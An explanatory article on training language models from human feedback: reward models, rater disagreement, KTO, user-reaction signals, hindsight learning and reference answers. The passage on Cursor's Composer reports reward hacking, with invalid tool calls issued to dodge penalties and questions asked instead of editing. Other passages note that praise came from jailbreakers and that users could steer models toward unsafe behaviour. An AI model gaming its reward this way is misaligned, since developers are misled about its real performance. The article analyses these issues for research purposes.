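Ignoring how strongly people prefer one response to another can have advantages. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also show that, with more than two responses, a reward model ranks each one by how often it beats the others on average, a voting rule called the Borda count. According to Halpern and colleagues, this rule favours compromises that most people can accept, though critics have long complained that it rewards blandness.

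The Borda count is also sensitive to which responses the developer generates. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer A to B, and the developer then adds a near-copy of B that everybody finds very slightly worse than B. A beats both B and the copy 60 per cent of the time. B beats A 40 per cent of the time and the copy every time, an average of 70 per cent, so B now ranks above A. Nobody's opinion of A or B has changed, but the count gives a trivial preference for one wording as much weight as a serious preference. Language models produce near-copies all the time because they can word the same answer in many slightly different ways.

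### The choice comes without its reason

One rater may choose a response because it is short, and another because the longer response contains an error, but their comparisons look identical. The reward model learns from many examples which features predict people's choices, and those features may have little to do with quality. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, mixing pairs that reflected opposite preferences tended to make the models learn superficial cues such as text format.

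Conflicting reasons are common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses, mostly to prompts from real users. After the researchers excluded pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference, raters disagreed about the better response in 39 per cent of pairs in one dataset and 24 per cent in the other. The amount of detail contributed to 38 per cent of disagreements in the first dataset and 44 per cent in the second. For example, the two responses to a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Ambiguous prompts contributed to about a fifth of disagreements in both datasets, and errors in the responses to 14 per cent in the first and 24 per cent in the second. These shares are approximate, because the researchers agreed only moderately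 on the causes.

Ordinary reward models predicted a clear winner on the disputed pairs, much as they did on pairs where raters agreed. On pairs that most raters had called a tie, one leading model gave the response it scored higher an average winning probability of 0.76. Training on such scores rewards a language model as much for taking one side of a dispute as for following a consensus.

Sometimes the missing reason is an instruction from the developer. Siththaranjan and colleagues used an Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs by which response was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. They tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful. The model trained only on the helpfulness half preferred the harmful response 52.4 per cent of the time, and the one trained only on the harmlessness half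 did so 3.7 per cent of the time. A model trained on both halves, without labels to distinguish them, did so 25.1 per cent of the time. The developer knew the reason for each choice and could have supplied it, but when raters interpret the same instructions differently, nobody may know which interpretation led to a choice.

### Hired raters and users choosing for themselves

The person who makes the comparison often did not write the prompt. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, selected partly through a screening test on sensitive content, and gave them detailed written instructions. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who sees only the prompt may misread what the user wanted. OpenAI also said that the procedure fits models to the preferences of its raters and the researchers who instruct them, which broader groups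 may not share.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about people, participants instead chose the response they would prefer to receive themselves. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) argue for relying more on users' own preferences in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They say that training on expert raters optimizes for preferences that researchers have defined, which may differ from those of users. They still kept a reward model trained on expert comparisons alongside the one they built from users' reactions.

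They had good reason to keep both. The woman with the tax question knows whether she has a second job and whether she wanted a figure or an explanation. A hired rater has to guess, but the developer can pay the rater to look up the allowance, and the rater has no stake in a lower bill. The user's choice is probably better evidence on questions of taste or personal circumstances, while a careful rater's is usually better on facts that take time to check. If a comparison doesn't record whether a user or a rater made it, this difference is lost too.

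Guidelines also affect how often raters agree. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models for systems that handle images as well as text, reports that rewriting the instructions after pilot rounds raised the share of comparisons without disagreement from 63 to 75 per cent. Agreement can rise because clearer instructions remove misunderstandings, or because they lead raters to apply the developer's preference.

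### How often raters agree

The raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, and a separate group who had not been screened agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time.

The agreement rate has hardly changed since, at least where the responses are close in quality. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, compare long research reports written by AI systems. Across 5,651 comparisons, two experts agreed 71.4 per cent of the time, and all the experts who judged a pair agreed in 57.8 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance, was 0.428, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers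 had kept only the two best reports for each question, because an obviously weak one would have taught the model little. Developers who collect comparisons close enough to be useful should therefore expect a fair amount of disagreement, however good the models and raters are.

Some papers report much higher figures, but these often measure something different. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public set of 40,476 comparisons, reports a kappa above 0.8 for each of its parts, but it uses a version of kappa that gives partial credit when two raters are close on a graded scale. Its predecessor, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), had a kappa of 0.489 on the raw judgements. This rose above 0.79 after processing that included keeping only the three most similar judgements for each pair, a step that guarantees a higher figure.

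Disagreement among raters limits how accurately any reward model can predict their choices. If every pair split the raters 82.7 to 17.3 per cent, two raters would agree 0.827² + 0.173² = 71.4 per cent of the time, as Lv's experts did. A perfect reward model without information about who was rating would then predict an individual's choice 82.7 per cent of the time. Some pairs are surely more divisive than others, which lowers this maximum for the same overall rate of agreement.

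Raters can also disagree with their own earlier choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat some of their comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same response both times in only 68.0 per cent of 75 cases. The sample is small, and the scale allowed ties, which makes a match less likely. Still, if people often depart from their own earlier choices, not every split among raters reflects a conflict of values.

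### Recording more than the choice

The simplest addition is a graded scale. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* let people say that one response was much better, slightly better or about the same. Initially strong preferences held up in 73.9 per cent of repeated comparisons and slight ones in 58.6 per cent, so the study used only the strong ones to test models. In the example of the 60–40 split, such a scale could show that the majority cared little and the minority a lot. It would not show how many mild preferences outweigh a strong one, since one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". It also would not show that both responses were bad. To find that out, a developer can ask people to rate each response separately, as OpenAI did with a seven-point quality scale when it evaluated InstructGPT.

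Developers can also ask raters for their reasons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters chose among seven grades and justified their choice in writing. This takes raters longer, and someone still has to turn the text into a training signal. Lv and colleagues instead tried to infer experts' criteria from their choices. They trained a model to write a weighted list of criteria for each research question, had an LLM judge score a pair of reports against the list, and rewarded the model if the report the experts preferred scored higher. The lists separated preferred from rejected reports better than generic criteria did. But a list can predict the experts' choice without containing their actual reasons, because many different criteria can favor the same report.

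Another approach is to model the raters as well as the responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of possible scores for each response. The range is wide where people or instructions conflict. On the combined Anthropic data, they ranked responses by a score near the bottom of each range. With the better of their two versions, the preference for harmful responses fell from 25.1 to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also found that predicting a range made it easier to find pairs on which raters disagreed. A wide range indicates a conflict but doesn't identify who is on which side, so it would not by itself show that the Pell Grant information matters to poorer students.

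To find such groups, a developer needs more than one comparison from each person. With only one each, the developer cannot tell a population in which nobody cares from one split evenly between strong opposing views, because both produce a 50 per cent vote. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough in theory to work out which types of rater exist and how common each is. They add that the time a person takes to choose may show how strongly that person feels. After identifying the groups, the developer still has to decide how much a large benefit to a few people should count against a small benefit to many. A developer who uses the ordinary method also makes that decision, by giving every vote the same weight.

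## Learning from buttons, edits and follow-up messages

Chatbot users usually see one response at a time, so they have nothing to compare it with. They may press a feedback button, keep or delete what the model wrote, or write back. Unlike a preference comparison, these reactions can show that a response was bad in itself, but the developer doesn't learn what the user would have preferred instead.

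### Predicting a thumbs-up

Developers can train a classifier, a model that sorts its input into categories, to predict whether people will press a button. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The classifier reads the conversation and the latest response, then estimates the probability *p* that the user will react with a thumbs-up. The loss is −ln *p* if the user does and −ln(1 − *p*) otherwise. When *p* is 0.1, the loss is 2.30 with a thumbs-up and 0.11 without one.

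This is nearly the same as the loss used for preference comparisons, but *p* depends on one response's score rather than on the difference between two. As a result, the score mixes the quality of the response with everything else that makes people press buttons. For example, a good joke may well get more thumbs-ups than a correctly calculated tax bill. The loss also treats the absence of a click as a "no", even when the user was satisfied but didn't bother to click.

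Meta tried the same method on thumbs-downs, "love" reactions, written feedback and whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. Only the classifiers for thumbs-ups and continued conversation were reliable enough to keep. Nie and colleagues used these two to choose which of the model's responses to real prompts to include in supervised fine-tuning. For the main reward in reinforcement learning, they used comparisons by trained annotators because user signals were still noisy after extensive filtering. In earlier work at Meta, Han and colleagues predicted love reactions, and their predictions closely tracked live rates across ten past updates (a correlation of 0.95). They warned against using that score alone because it mainly captures a positive tone.

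### Training directly on good and bad examples

A developer can also train the language model directly on the ratings, without the classifier. The best-known method is Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*. It needs only responses labeled "desirable" or "undesirable", and the two kinds don't have to answer the same prompts. The method is named after Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

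The method starts from the same quantity as DPO, the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become since training began:

r = log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The loss for one example is then

desirable: λ_D × (1 − sigmoid(β(r − z)))

undesirable: λ_U × sigmoid(β(r − z))

The reference point *z* is an estimate of how far the model as a whole has moved from its starting version. With *z* at 0 and the other constants at 1, every example begins with a loss of 0.5. If a response becomes twice as likely, its loss falls to 0.33 if it has a thumbs-up and rises to 0.67 if it has a thumbs-down.

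The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for an imbalance between thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. If users left nine thumbs-ups for every thumbs-down, setting λ_U nine times as high as λ_D would give both groups the same total weight. According to *SLIME* (2026), a paper on a newer loss of the same family, these weights let the method handle extreme imbalances.

The shape of the sigmoid also affects how Kahneman-Tversky optimization treats labels that contradict what the model has learned. If training has made a response a hundred times less likely and a user then gives it a thumbs-up, the push towards that response is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 at the start of training. DPO pushes hardest on such examples, while Kahneman-Tversky optimization largely ignores them. Ignoring them helps if the user clicked the wrong button, but the model also learns little from hard cases that the user got right.

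Ethayarajh and colleagues found their method at least as good as DPO at every model size they tried, as judged by GPT-4. But they made their labels by splitting up preference pairs and marking each preferred response desirable and each rejected one undesirable. They call this naive, since a rejected response may still be good. The result shows that the loss function works without paired data, but it's weak evidence about how well it works on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users.

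### Accepting or ignoring a suggestion

Programmers give feedback on a model's code by using it or not, even if they never press a rating button. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has built two training systems that use this feedback. Everything known about their results comes from the company's own posts.

The first system trains Tab, a feature that predicts the programmer's next change and displays it as a suggestion. She accepts it with the Tab key or ignores it and carries on typing. In a simplified version of the reward described by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average

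0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more. According to a 2022 analysis that the Cursor team cites, GitHub's Copilot, a rival product, used a separate small model to score suggestions and hid any that scored below 15 per cent. Cursor instead trained the suggesting model itself not to make suggestions that users were unlikely to accept.

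The new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28 per cent higher share of them, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If users had accepted 30 out of 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 out of 79 and ignore 49 instead of 70. On these figures, the model mainly learned when to show nothing. That helps users concentrate, but the figures don't show that the suggestions themselves got better.

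### A new coding model every five hours

A programmer can accept a suggestion in a fraction of a second and may delete the code a minute later. For Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code, Cursor looks at what happens afterwards. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a training cycle that takes about five hours.

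First, Cursor records users' interactions with the current version of Composer. These amount to billions of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Cursor turns the users' reactions into rewards, then calculates how to adjust the model's parameters. It runs the adjusted model through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check whether the model has become worse in some unexpected way. If the results are good, Cursor releases the model and the next cycle begins.

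Speed matters because this kind of reinforcement learning estimates how to improve a model from actions that the same model took. After an update, users' earlier reactions apply to a slightly different model, so the estimate is no longer exact. Cursor says that the signal is noisy and needs large batches even with fresh data, and that stale data would also make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

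Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. The model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3 per cent. The company published no sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates. If the 3.13 per cent is a relative change, and one response in ten drew a dissatisfied follow-up before, the new rate would be about 9.7 per cent. A change that small could still matter in a heavily used product. The training rewards something close to the first two measures, so they are the most likely to improve, even if the code is no better in other ways. A count of bugs that surfaced weeks later would be stronger evidence that the code had improved.

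Cursor also reports two cases of reward hacking. One involved tool calls, the fixed-format commands Composer uses to read files and run programs. Cursor originally threw away any example with an invalid call, so the model learned to avoid a negative reward by issuing invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

The second case involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so a response that asked a question instead of editing couldn't lose points for bad code. If a good edit earned 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0, asking would score better on average whenever an edit had less than a 50% chance of success. Tab's reward works this way intentionally, because showing nothing is often the right choice. Composer, however, would eventually have learned to write hardly any code. Cursor noticed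 that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users than in simulated tasks but also harder to get away with, because people who need working code will object. That is plausible when the failure is obvious to the user, but the company says it caught the shift towards questions through its own monitoring, and users' reactions had already passed through the faulty reward. The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, which is the point in dispute.

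Coding is also a favourable case because users usually react to Composer's edits within an hour, and an edit that the user keeps is fairly concrete evidence of usefulness. Cursor expects longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, since users will be judging a finished piece of work. In most chats there is no edit to keep or delete, and the best evidence is what the user writes next.

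### What people write next

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) divides the feedback in follow-up messages into five categories. One of the three researchers read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and excluded those that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223 conversations, 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in total. The tax conversation from earlier can illustrate each category.

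| Category | Possible message after the answer of 8,000 | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing | "What would my bill be if I earned 40,000?" | 37 |
| Correction | "No, the first 10,000 is tax-free" | 18 |
| Complaint without a correction | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Request for clarification | "Does that include the tax-free part?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Thank you!" | 9 |

Corrections are the most useful to developers because they contain the missing information. A complaint with no details can still be used to label a response as a bad example. Requests for clarification are harder to interpret, since they often mean that the response was broadly right but incomplete. Developers can recognize a rephrased question only from the whole conversation, because by itself it looks like a new question.

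The researchers then had a language model look for feedback. In the conversations they had read themselves, it reported 134 cases, but only 58 were correct, and it missed over two-fifths of the real cases. They argue that many of the false alarms were debatable, and the model never confused praise with criticism. It extracted about 174,000 examples from the full collection, with roughly 15 negative ones for each positive one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think this imbalance is natural, because users may get a better answer by correcting the model but not by thanking it.

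After three small base models were fine-tuned on about 8,400 responses that had received praise, a human judge preferred their responses to those from the same models before fine-tuning in 69 to 81.5 per cent of cases. But base models would probably have improved with almost any decent set of chat responses, so this comparison can't show how much the praise contributed.

Feedback is also common in WildChat. For *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify WildChat's user messages. They found that 26.5 per cent were new attempts at an earlier request with some feedback added, while only 1.25 per cent were praise. After the fifth turn of a conversation, the share of new attempts with feedback rose to 83 per cent, presumably because most satisfied users have left by then.

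### Learning from hindsight

Most of these methods reduce a message to a single label, such as "bad", for the whole response. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead use the message to work out which words were at fault. This is possible because models can often correct a response after reading a complaint about it.

Take their example of a user who asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet." The user then objects: "I said YES or NO only." The developer puts the objection into the prompt, marked as a future message that should guide the answer, and runs the same model over its original response again. The model doesn't write anything new at this stage. It only calculates how likely each token of the old response would have been if it had known about the objection. The training signal for token number *i* is

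A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(y_i | x, earlier tokens)

where *x* is the conversation up to the response and *o* is the user's next message.

Suppose the model gave "YES" a probability of 0.7 and the comma after it 0.6. When the user's objection is added to the context, these become 0.8 and 0.05. The signal for "YES" is ln(0.8/0.7), or about +0.13, and the signal for the comma is ln(0.05/0.6), or about −2.48. Training therefore makes "YES" slightly more likely and the comma much less likely. Since the probabilities of everything that could follow "YES" must add up to one, stopping there becomes more likely. A thumbs-down would also have counted against "YES", even though the user wanted that part.

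The update can also affect how the model answers the next person who asks for YES or NO, which a correction within the conversation can't do. The developer doesn't need a reward model, a second response or a label for the message. If the next message is unrelated to the response, the two sets of probabilities are nearly the same and the model learns almost nothing. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for an email to a teammate and then asks for the answer to 27 × 4, and the signal is close to zero throughout the email.

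The experiment described earlier, on 14,000 WildChat conversations, tested this method. The conversations came from WildFeedback, a subset that other researchers had selected because users showed dissatisfaction or asked for changes. Qwen3-8B, the larger of two models from Alibaba, improved on all five measures, including AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model judges responses to instructions. Its win rate on that test rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1 per cent, but its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on randomly chosen WildChat conversations instead, it gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 points on the hard prompts.

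These gains are modest, but the set-up was unfavourable because the logged responses came from other models, the kind of stale data that Cursor tries to avoid. The method did much better at adapting a model to one person's taste. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries, the trained model's responses beat the original model's more than 85 per cent of the time. Real users are less consistent, though, and the simulated user and the judge were copies of the same model, given the same description of what the user liked.

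Hindsight only helps if the user is right, or at least asking for something the developer wants to provide. If the woman with the tax question had objected to a correct figure, training could have taught the model her mistake. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish benign from hostile feedback, and that users could gradually steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt for interpreting what users say.

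### Rewriting the response the user rejected

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used follow-up messages to create preference comparisons. If a user asked for an improvement, a small Llama model rewrote the earlier response to match the request, and the rewrite counted as preferred to the original. They then trained the model on these pairs with a version of DPO that also used a summary of each user's tastes, drawn from past conversations. For requests without useful feedback, they had the model write 64 responses and used a reward model, which was also given the summary, to pick the best and the worst.

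In a test on later conversations from WildChat users, OpenAI's o3 model judged whether a given user would prefer the Llama model's response to ChatGPT's original one. The Llama model won 32.5 per cent of these comparisons before it was trained on rewrites guided by feedback, and 52.0 per cent afterwards. In a smaller study, ten people preferred the trained model's responses to the untrained model's in 72.6 per cent of cases.

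Feedback accounts for only part of that improvement. The researchers also trained a model on responses written from scratch, without the original response or the user's comment, and it reached 46.3 per cent. That model achieved about 14 points of the 19.5-point gain, so adding the user's comments contributed fewer than 6. On AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for response length, the two models were almost equal, at 35.2 per cent with feedback and 34.7 without. This suggests that the comments mostly taught the model what WildChat users like and did little to improve its general skill at following instructions.

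Filtering made a larger difference. The researchers discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality pairs. Without this step, the gain on the test with WildChat users fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. The reasons they list include harmful feedback, poor prompts and comments that contradict earlier requests. The users' comments were also originally about different text, because the researchers had replaced ChatGPT's responses with ones from Llama to avoid training on ChatGPT's output.

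The paper also reports that the average score on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent. But the training conversations behind that result were simulated. The "users" pointed to faulty steps that human experts had already found in mathematical solutions, so their feedback was about as reliable as user feedback can be.

### Is the feedback too noisy?

Liu and colleagues are the most sceptical of the researchers who have trained models on this kind of data. They took prompts whose responses had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini answer them both from scratch and with the complaint in view. They then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on each set of answers. The scores below come from MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by researchers, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. In each cell, the first figure is for training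 on the answers written from scratch and the second is for training on the answers that used the complaint.

| Model and source of prompts | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, LMSYS-Chat-1M | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Vicuna 7B, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| Mistral 7B, LMSYS-Chat-1M | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| Mistral 7B, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three out of four cases on the short questions and hurt in all four on the long ones. Vicuna even ended up below the 26.0 it scored on WildBench before this training. The researchers suggest this may be because WildBench requests already make clear what the user wants, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely. They also tried Kahneman-Tversky optimization, with praise and complaints as the two labels, and again got mixed results.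 With LMSYS-Chat-1M data, it left Vicuna's MT-Bench score unchanged and lowered its WildBench score to 21.3.

Praise seems to be worse training data than complaints. In LMSYS-Chat-1M it often came from the jailbreakers mentioned earlier, and in both collections the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. A developer who rewards praised responses may therefore be rewarding a model for breaking its rules. Penalising responses that drew complaints would not mainly punish refusals, at least in these logs. Refusals made up less than 3 per cent of responses and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere, so most complaints weren't about them.

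Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in September 2026 that the feedback is useful and that the usual way of measuring its usefulness is faulty. They had two models revise flawed responses with and without the user's feedback, and an LLM judge decided whether each revision fixed the problem. On 1,000 examples from real conversations, the larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed 89 per cent with feedback and 70 per cent without. The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, fixed 53 per cent with feedback and 26 per cent without.

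But when a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions directly, it tended to choose the one made without feedback. For the larger model's revisions of real conversations, it chose the version without feedback 55 per cent of the time and the version with feedback 33 per cent. In 215 cases, only the version with feedback appeared to fix the problem, but Gemini chose that version in 34 per cent of them. For the smaller model, it chose the fixed version in 54 per cent of 274 such cases.

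They found two likely reasons. Revisions made with feedback more often changed the content, by correcting a fact or adding a missing step, while those made without it more often improved the style, which appealed to the judge. Models were also worse at recognizing a fix for an error they couldn't repair by themselves. In a separate test, Gemini 3 Flash chose the corrected response 88 per cent of the time when it had been able to fix the error without feedback, and 72 per cent when it had needed feedback. If this holds generally, an automatic judge is most likely to undervalue feedback when the user knows something the model doesn't.

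The two judges contradict each other partly because they had different information and measured different things. The one that decided whether a problem was fixed saw the user's feedback and checked whether the revision did what the user asked for, which favours revisions written with that feedback. The one that compared revisions saw only the conversation up to the original question, so it could not know what had annoyed the user.

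The first judge is also unreliable on real conversations. When the researchers checked a sample of its verdicts by hand, Cohen's kappa was 0.24, only modestly better than chance. Kappa can be low even if most verdicts match, because it discounts agreement expected by chance, which is high when nearly every answer is the same. If the judge and the checker each called 80 per cent of revisions fixed, for example, a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed on 76 per cent of cases. Even so, an error rate like that matters a lot for the 215 cases, because the researchers selected each one using two such verdicts, so some of the "unfixed" versions that the second judge preferred were probably fine.

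It matters less for the main finding. Random errors in the verdicts would tend to shrink the gap between 89 and 70 per cent, though a judge that gives too much credit to any visible response to the feedback could widen it. The researchers also ran the test on responses they had deliberately damaged, for instance by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. On these, kappa was 0.81, and the larger model fixed 95.6 per cent of the errors with feedback and 86.3 per cent without. Telling the model only that its response was wrong still helped a little on average. So there is good evidence that feedback helps, but how much it helps in real conversations is uncertain.

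These results don't refute those of Liu and colleagues. The real examples had been filtered for criticism that applies to everyone with the same question, and the simulated feedback on damaged responses was correct by design. The researchers also didn't train a model. They expect their findings to carry over to training, but they showed only that a model can use a valid complaint to repair the response it was about. Liu and colleagues tested whether training on a large, lightly sorted collection of complaints makes a model better at answering new questions. Bias in the judge may have affected their scores too, but it is unlikely to explain a fall of 20 points on WildBench. Even when their reward model was given the complaint, it scored the answer that used the complaint higher only 48 per cent of the time.

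On balance, the evidence therefore favours using complaints selectively. A specific correction is worth using if someone has checked it, or if it at least passes a filter. Praise and unsorted follow-ups are much riskier, which is consistent with the small gains that Jin's and Kleine Buening's teams each got from unfiltered conversations. The remaining disagreement is largely about who should judge the improved response. The users who complained know best what they wanted, but none of these studies could go back and ask them.

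## Feedback and reference answers as two ways of teaching

When the woman with the tax question presses thumbs-down, the developer learns that 8,000 was a bad answer, but not what the model should have answered. A tax adviser supplies that by working out that she owes 6,000. Reinforcement learning researchers call the rating evaluative feedback and the adviser's answer instructive feedback.

Purely evaluative feedback depends on what the learner did. The user's thumbs-down applies to the model's answer of 8,000, and an answer of 2,000 would have needed its own rating. The rating also doesn't show whether a better answer exists, so the learner has to try others to find out. Purely instructive feedback is independent of the learner's attempt. The adviser's answer is 6,000 whatever the model writes, so a developer can prepare it before training starts and use it as a reference answer.

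### The same update at a twentieth of the strength

For a prompt *x* with reference answer *y\**, supervised fine-tuning minimizes the loss

−log π(y\*|x)

so each update changes the model's parameters in the direction

∇ log π(y\*|x)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction of change that raises a quantity fastest. In reinforcement learning the corresponding direction is the policy gradient, which is the average of

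r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y|x)

over the responses *y* that the model itself writes, where *r* is the reward.

Suppose the model has only three answers to the tax question. It gives 8,000 with probability 0.70, because it forgets the allowance. It gives 2,000 with probability 0.25, because it taxes only the tax-free part. It gives the right answer, 6,000, with probability 0.05. If the right answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the average gradient is 0.05 × ∇ log π(6,000|x). This is the gradient from supervised fine-tuning multiplied by 0.05. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that the multiplier is the pass rate, the model's chance of answering correctly.

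The effect on each answer is visible in a simplified case where the model keeps a separate adjustable score for each answer and the probabilities are proportional to e^score.

| Answer | Probability | Push from the reference answer | Average push from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.035 |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.0125 |
| 6,000 | 0.05 | +0.95 | +0.0475 |

Adding these pushes to the scores once raises the probability of 6,000 from 5 to 19 per cent with the reference answer and to 5.4 per cent with the reward. A real model has no separate score for each answer, but the factor of 20 holds for any set of parameters.

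The developer can't compute the average exactly, so they estimate it from a few responses. If the model answers eight times, the chance that at least one answer is 6,000 is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 per cent. In the other 66 per cent of cases, every response scores 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Training on the reference answer, by contrast, raises the probability of 6,000 on every pass.

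Developers can give a rare success more weight in training. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the update weights each response by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A single success in a group of eight gets a weight of +2.65, while each success gets +1 when half the group succeeds. But Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the weights are all zero if every response fails, so the hardest problems contribute nothing to the update.

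*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* instead averages over only the successful responses. According to *ANCORA* (2026), this makes the expected update equal to the supervised gradient multiplied by the chance of at least one success. In the tax example, that raises the multiplier from 0.05 to 0.34 with eight responses and to 0.95 with 59. But if the model gave 6,000 only once in 10,000 attempts, eight responses would include it less than 0.1 per cent of the time, and reweighting the responses could not make up for its absence.

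### What reference answers can and cannot teach

A reference answer can teach a model something it would almost never have written, such as a tax allowance that changed after pretraining. But somebody has to know the answer first. If the tax adviser who wrote it misread the rules, the model is trained on the mistake on every pass. For supervised fine-tuning, the author also has to write the whole response, which takes a lot of work for a long report and may be impossible for a problem that nobody has solved.

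Because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, training on one good answer also makes the others less likely, unless the model generalizes from it. For example, training on "You owe 6,000" can make "6,000, since the first 10,000 is tax-free" less likely, even though both are correct.

*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) connects this problem to the gradient. The paper shows that supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for reproducing the reference exactly, divided by the model's probability of producing the reference. In the tax example, this division multiplies the reward by 20. The paper argues that this causes trouble when the reference is unlikely only because of its wording, since the model then makes large changes to imitate that wording.

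Their remedy is to multiply the loss for each token by the probability the model already gives it. They tested this on five models, training each on 100,000 worked solutions to mathematical problems. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on five benchmarks from 15.9 to 18.0 per cent, while the modified version raised it to 31.6. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the same model's score from 15.9 to 12.6 per cent, while the modified version raised it to 27.1.

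These results suggest that imitating unlikely wording can do real damage to a model that already knows a lot of mathematics. The modified loss that remedies this would probably be a poor way to teach a new tax allowance, because the correct figure is the unlikely token and the model would learn it slowly.

Reference answers may also teach a model to state things it doesn't know. Suppose the model has never come across this country's allowance. Training it to answer 6,000 teaches it to give a precise figure it has no basis for, and it may do the same for other countries whose rules it has never seen. An author could avoid this by writing "I don't know" when the model lacks the fact. But a reference answer doesn't depend on the model's attempt, so the author would have to find out separately which facts the model lacks.

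### What feedback can and cannot teach

Judging a response is often easier than writing one. A person who couldn't write a good wedding speech can still tell which of two speeches is better, and a programmer can write a program that checks software they couldn't have written themselves. Feedback can therefore reward responses that are better than any the rater could write, whereas a model that imitates reference answers learns only from the work of the people who wrote them.

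Feedback can also depend on what the model knows. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and "I don't know" scores 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. The developer has to choose that penalty deliberately. Without it, wrong answers and "I don't know" both score 0, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it.

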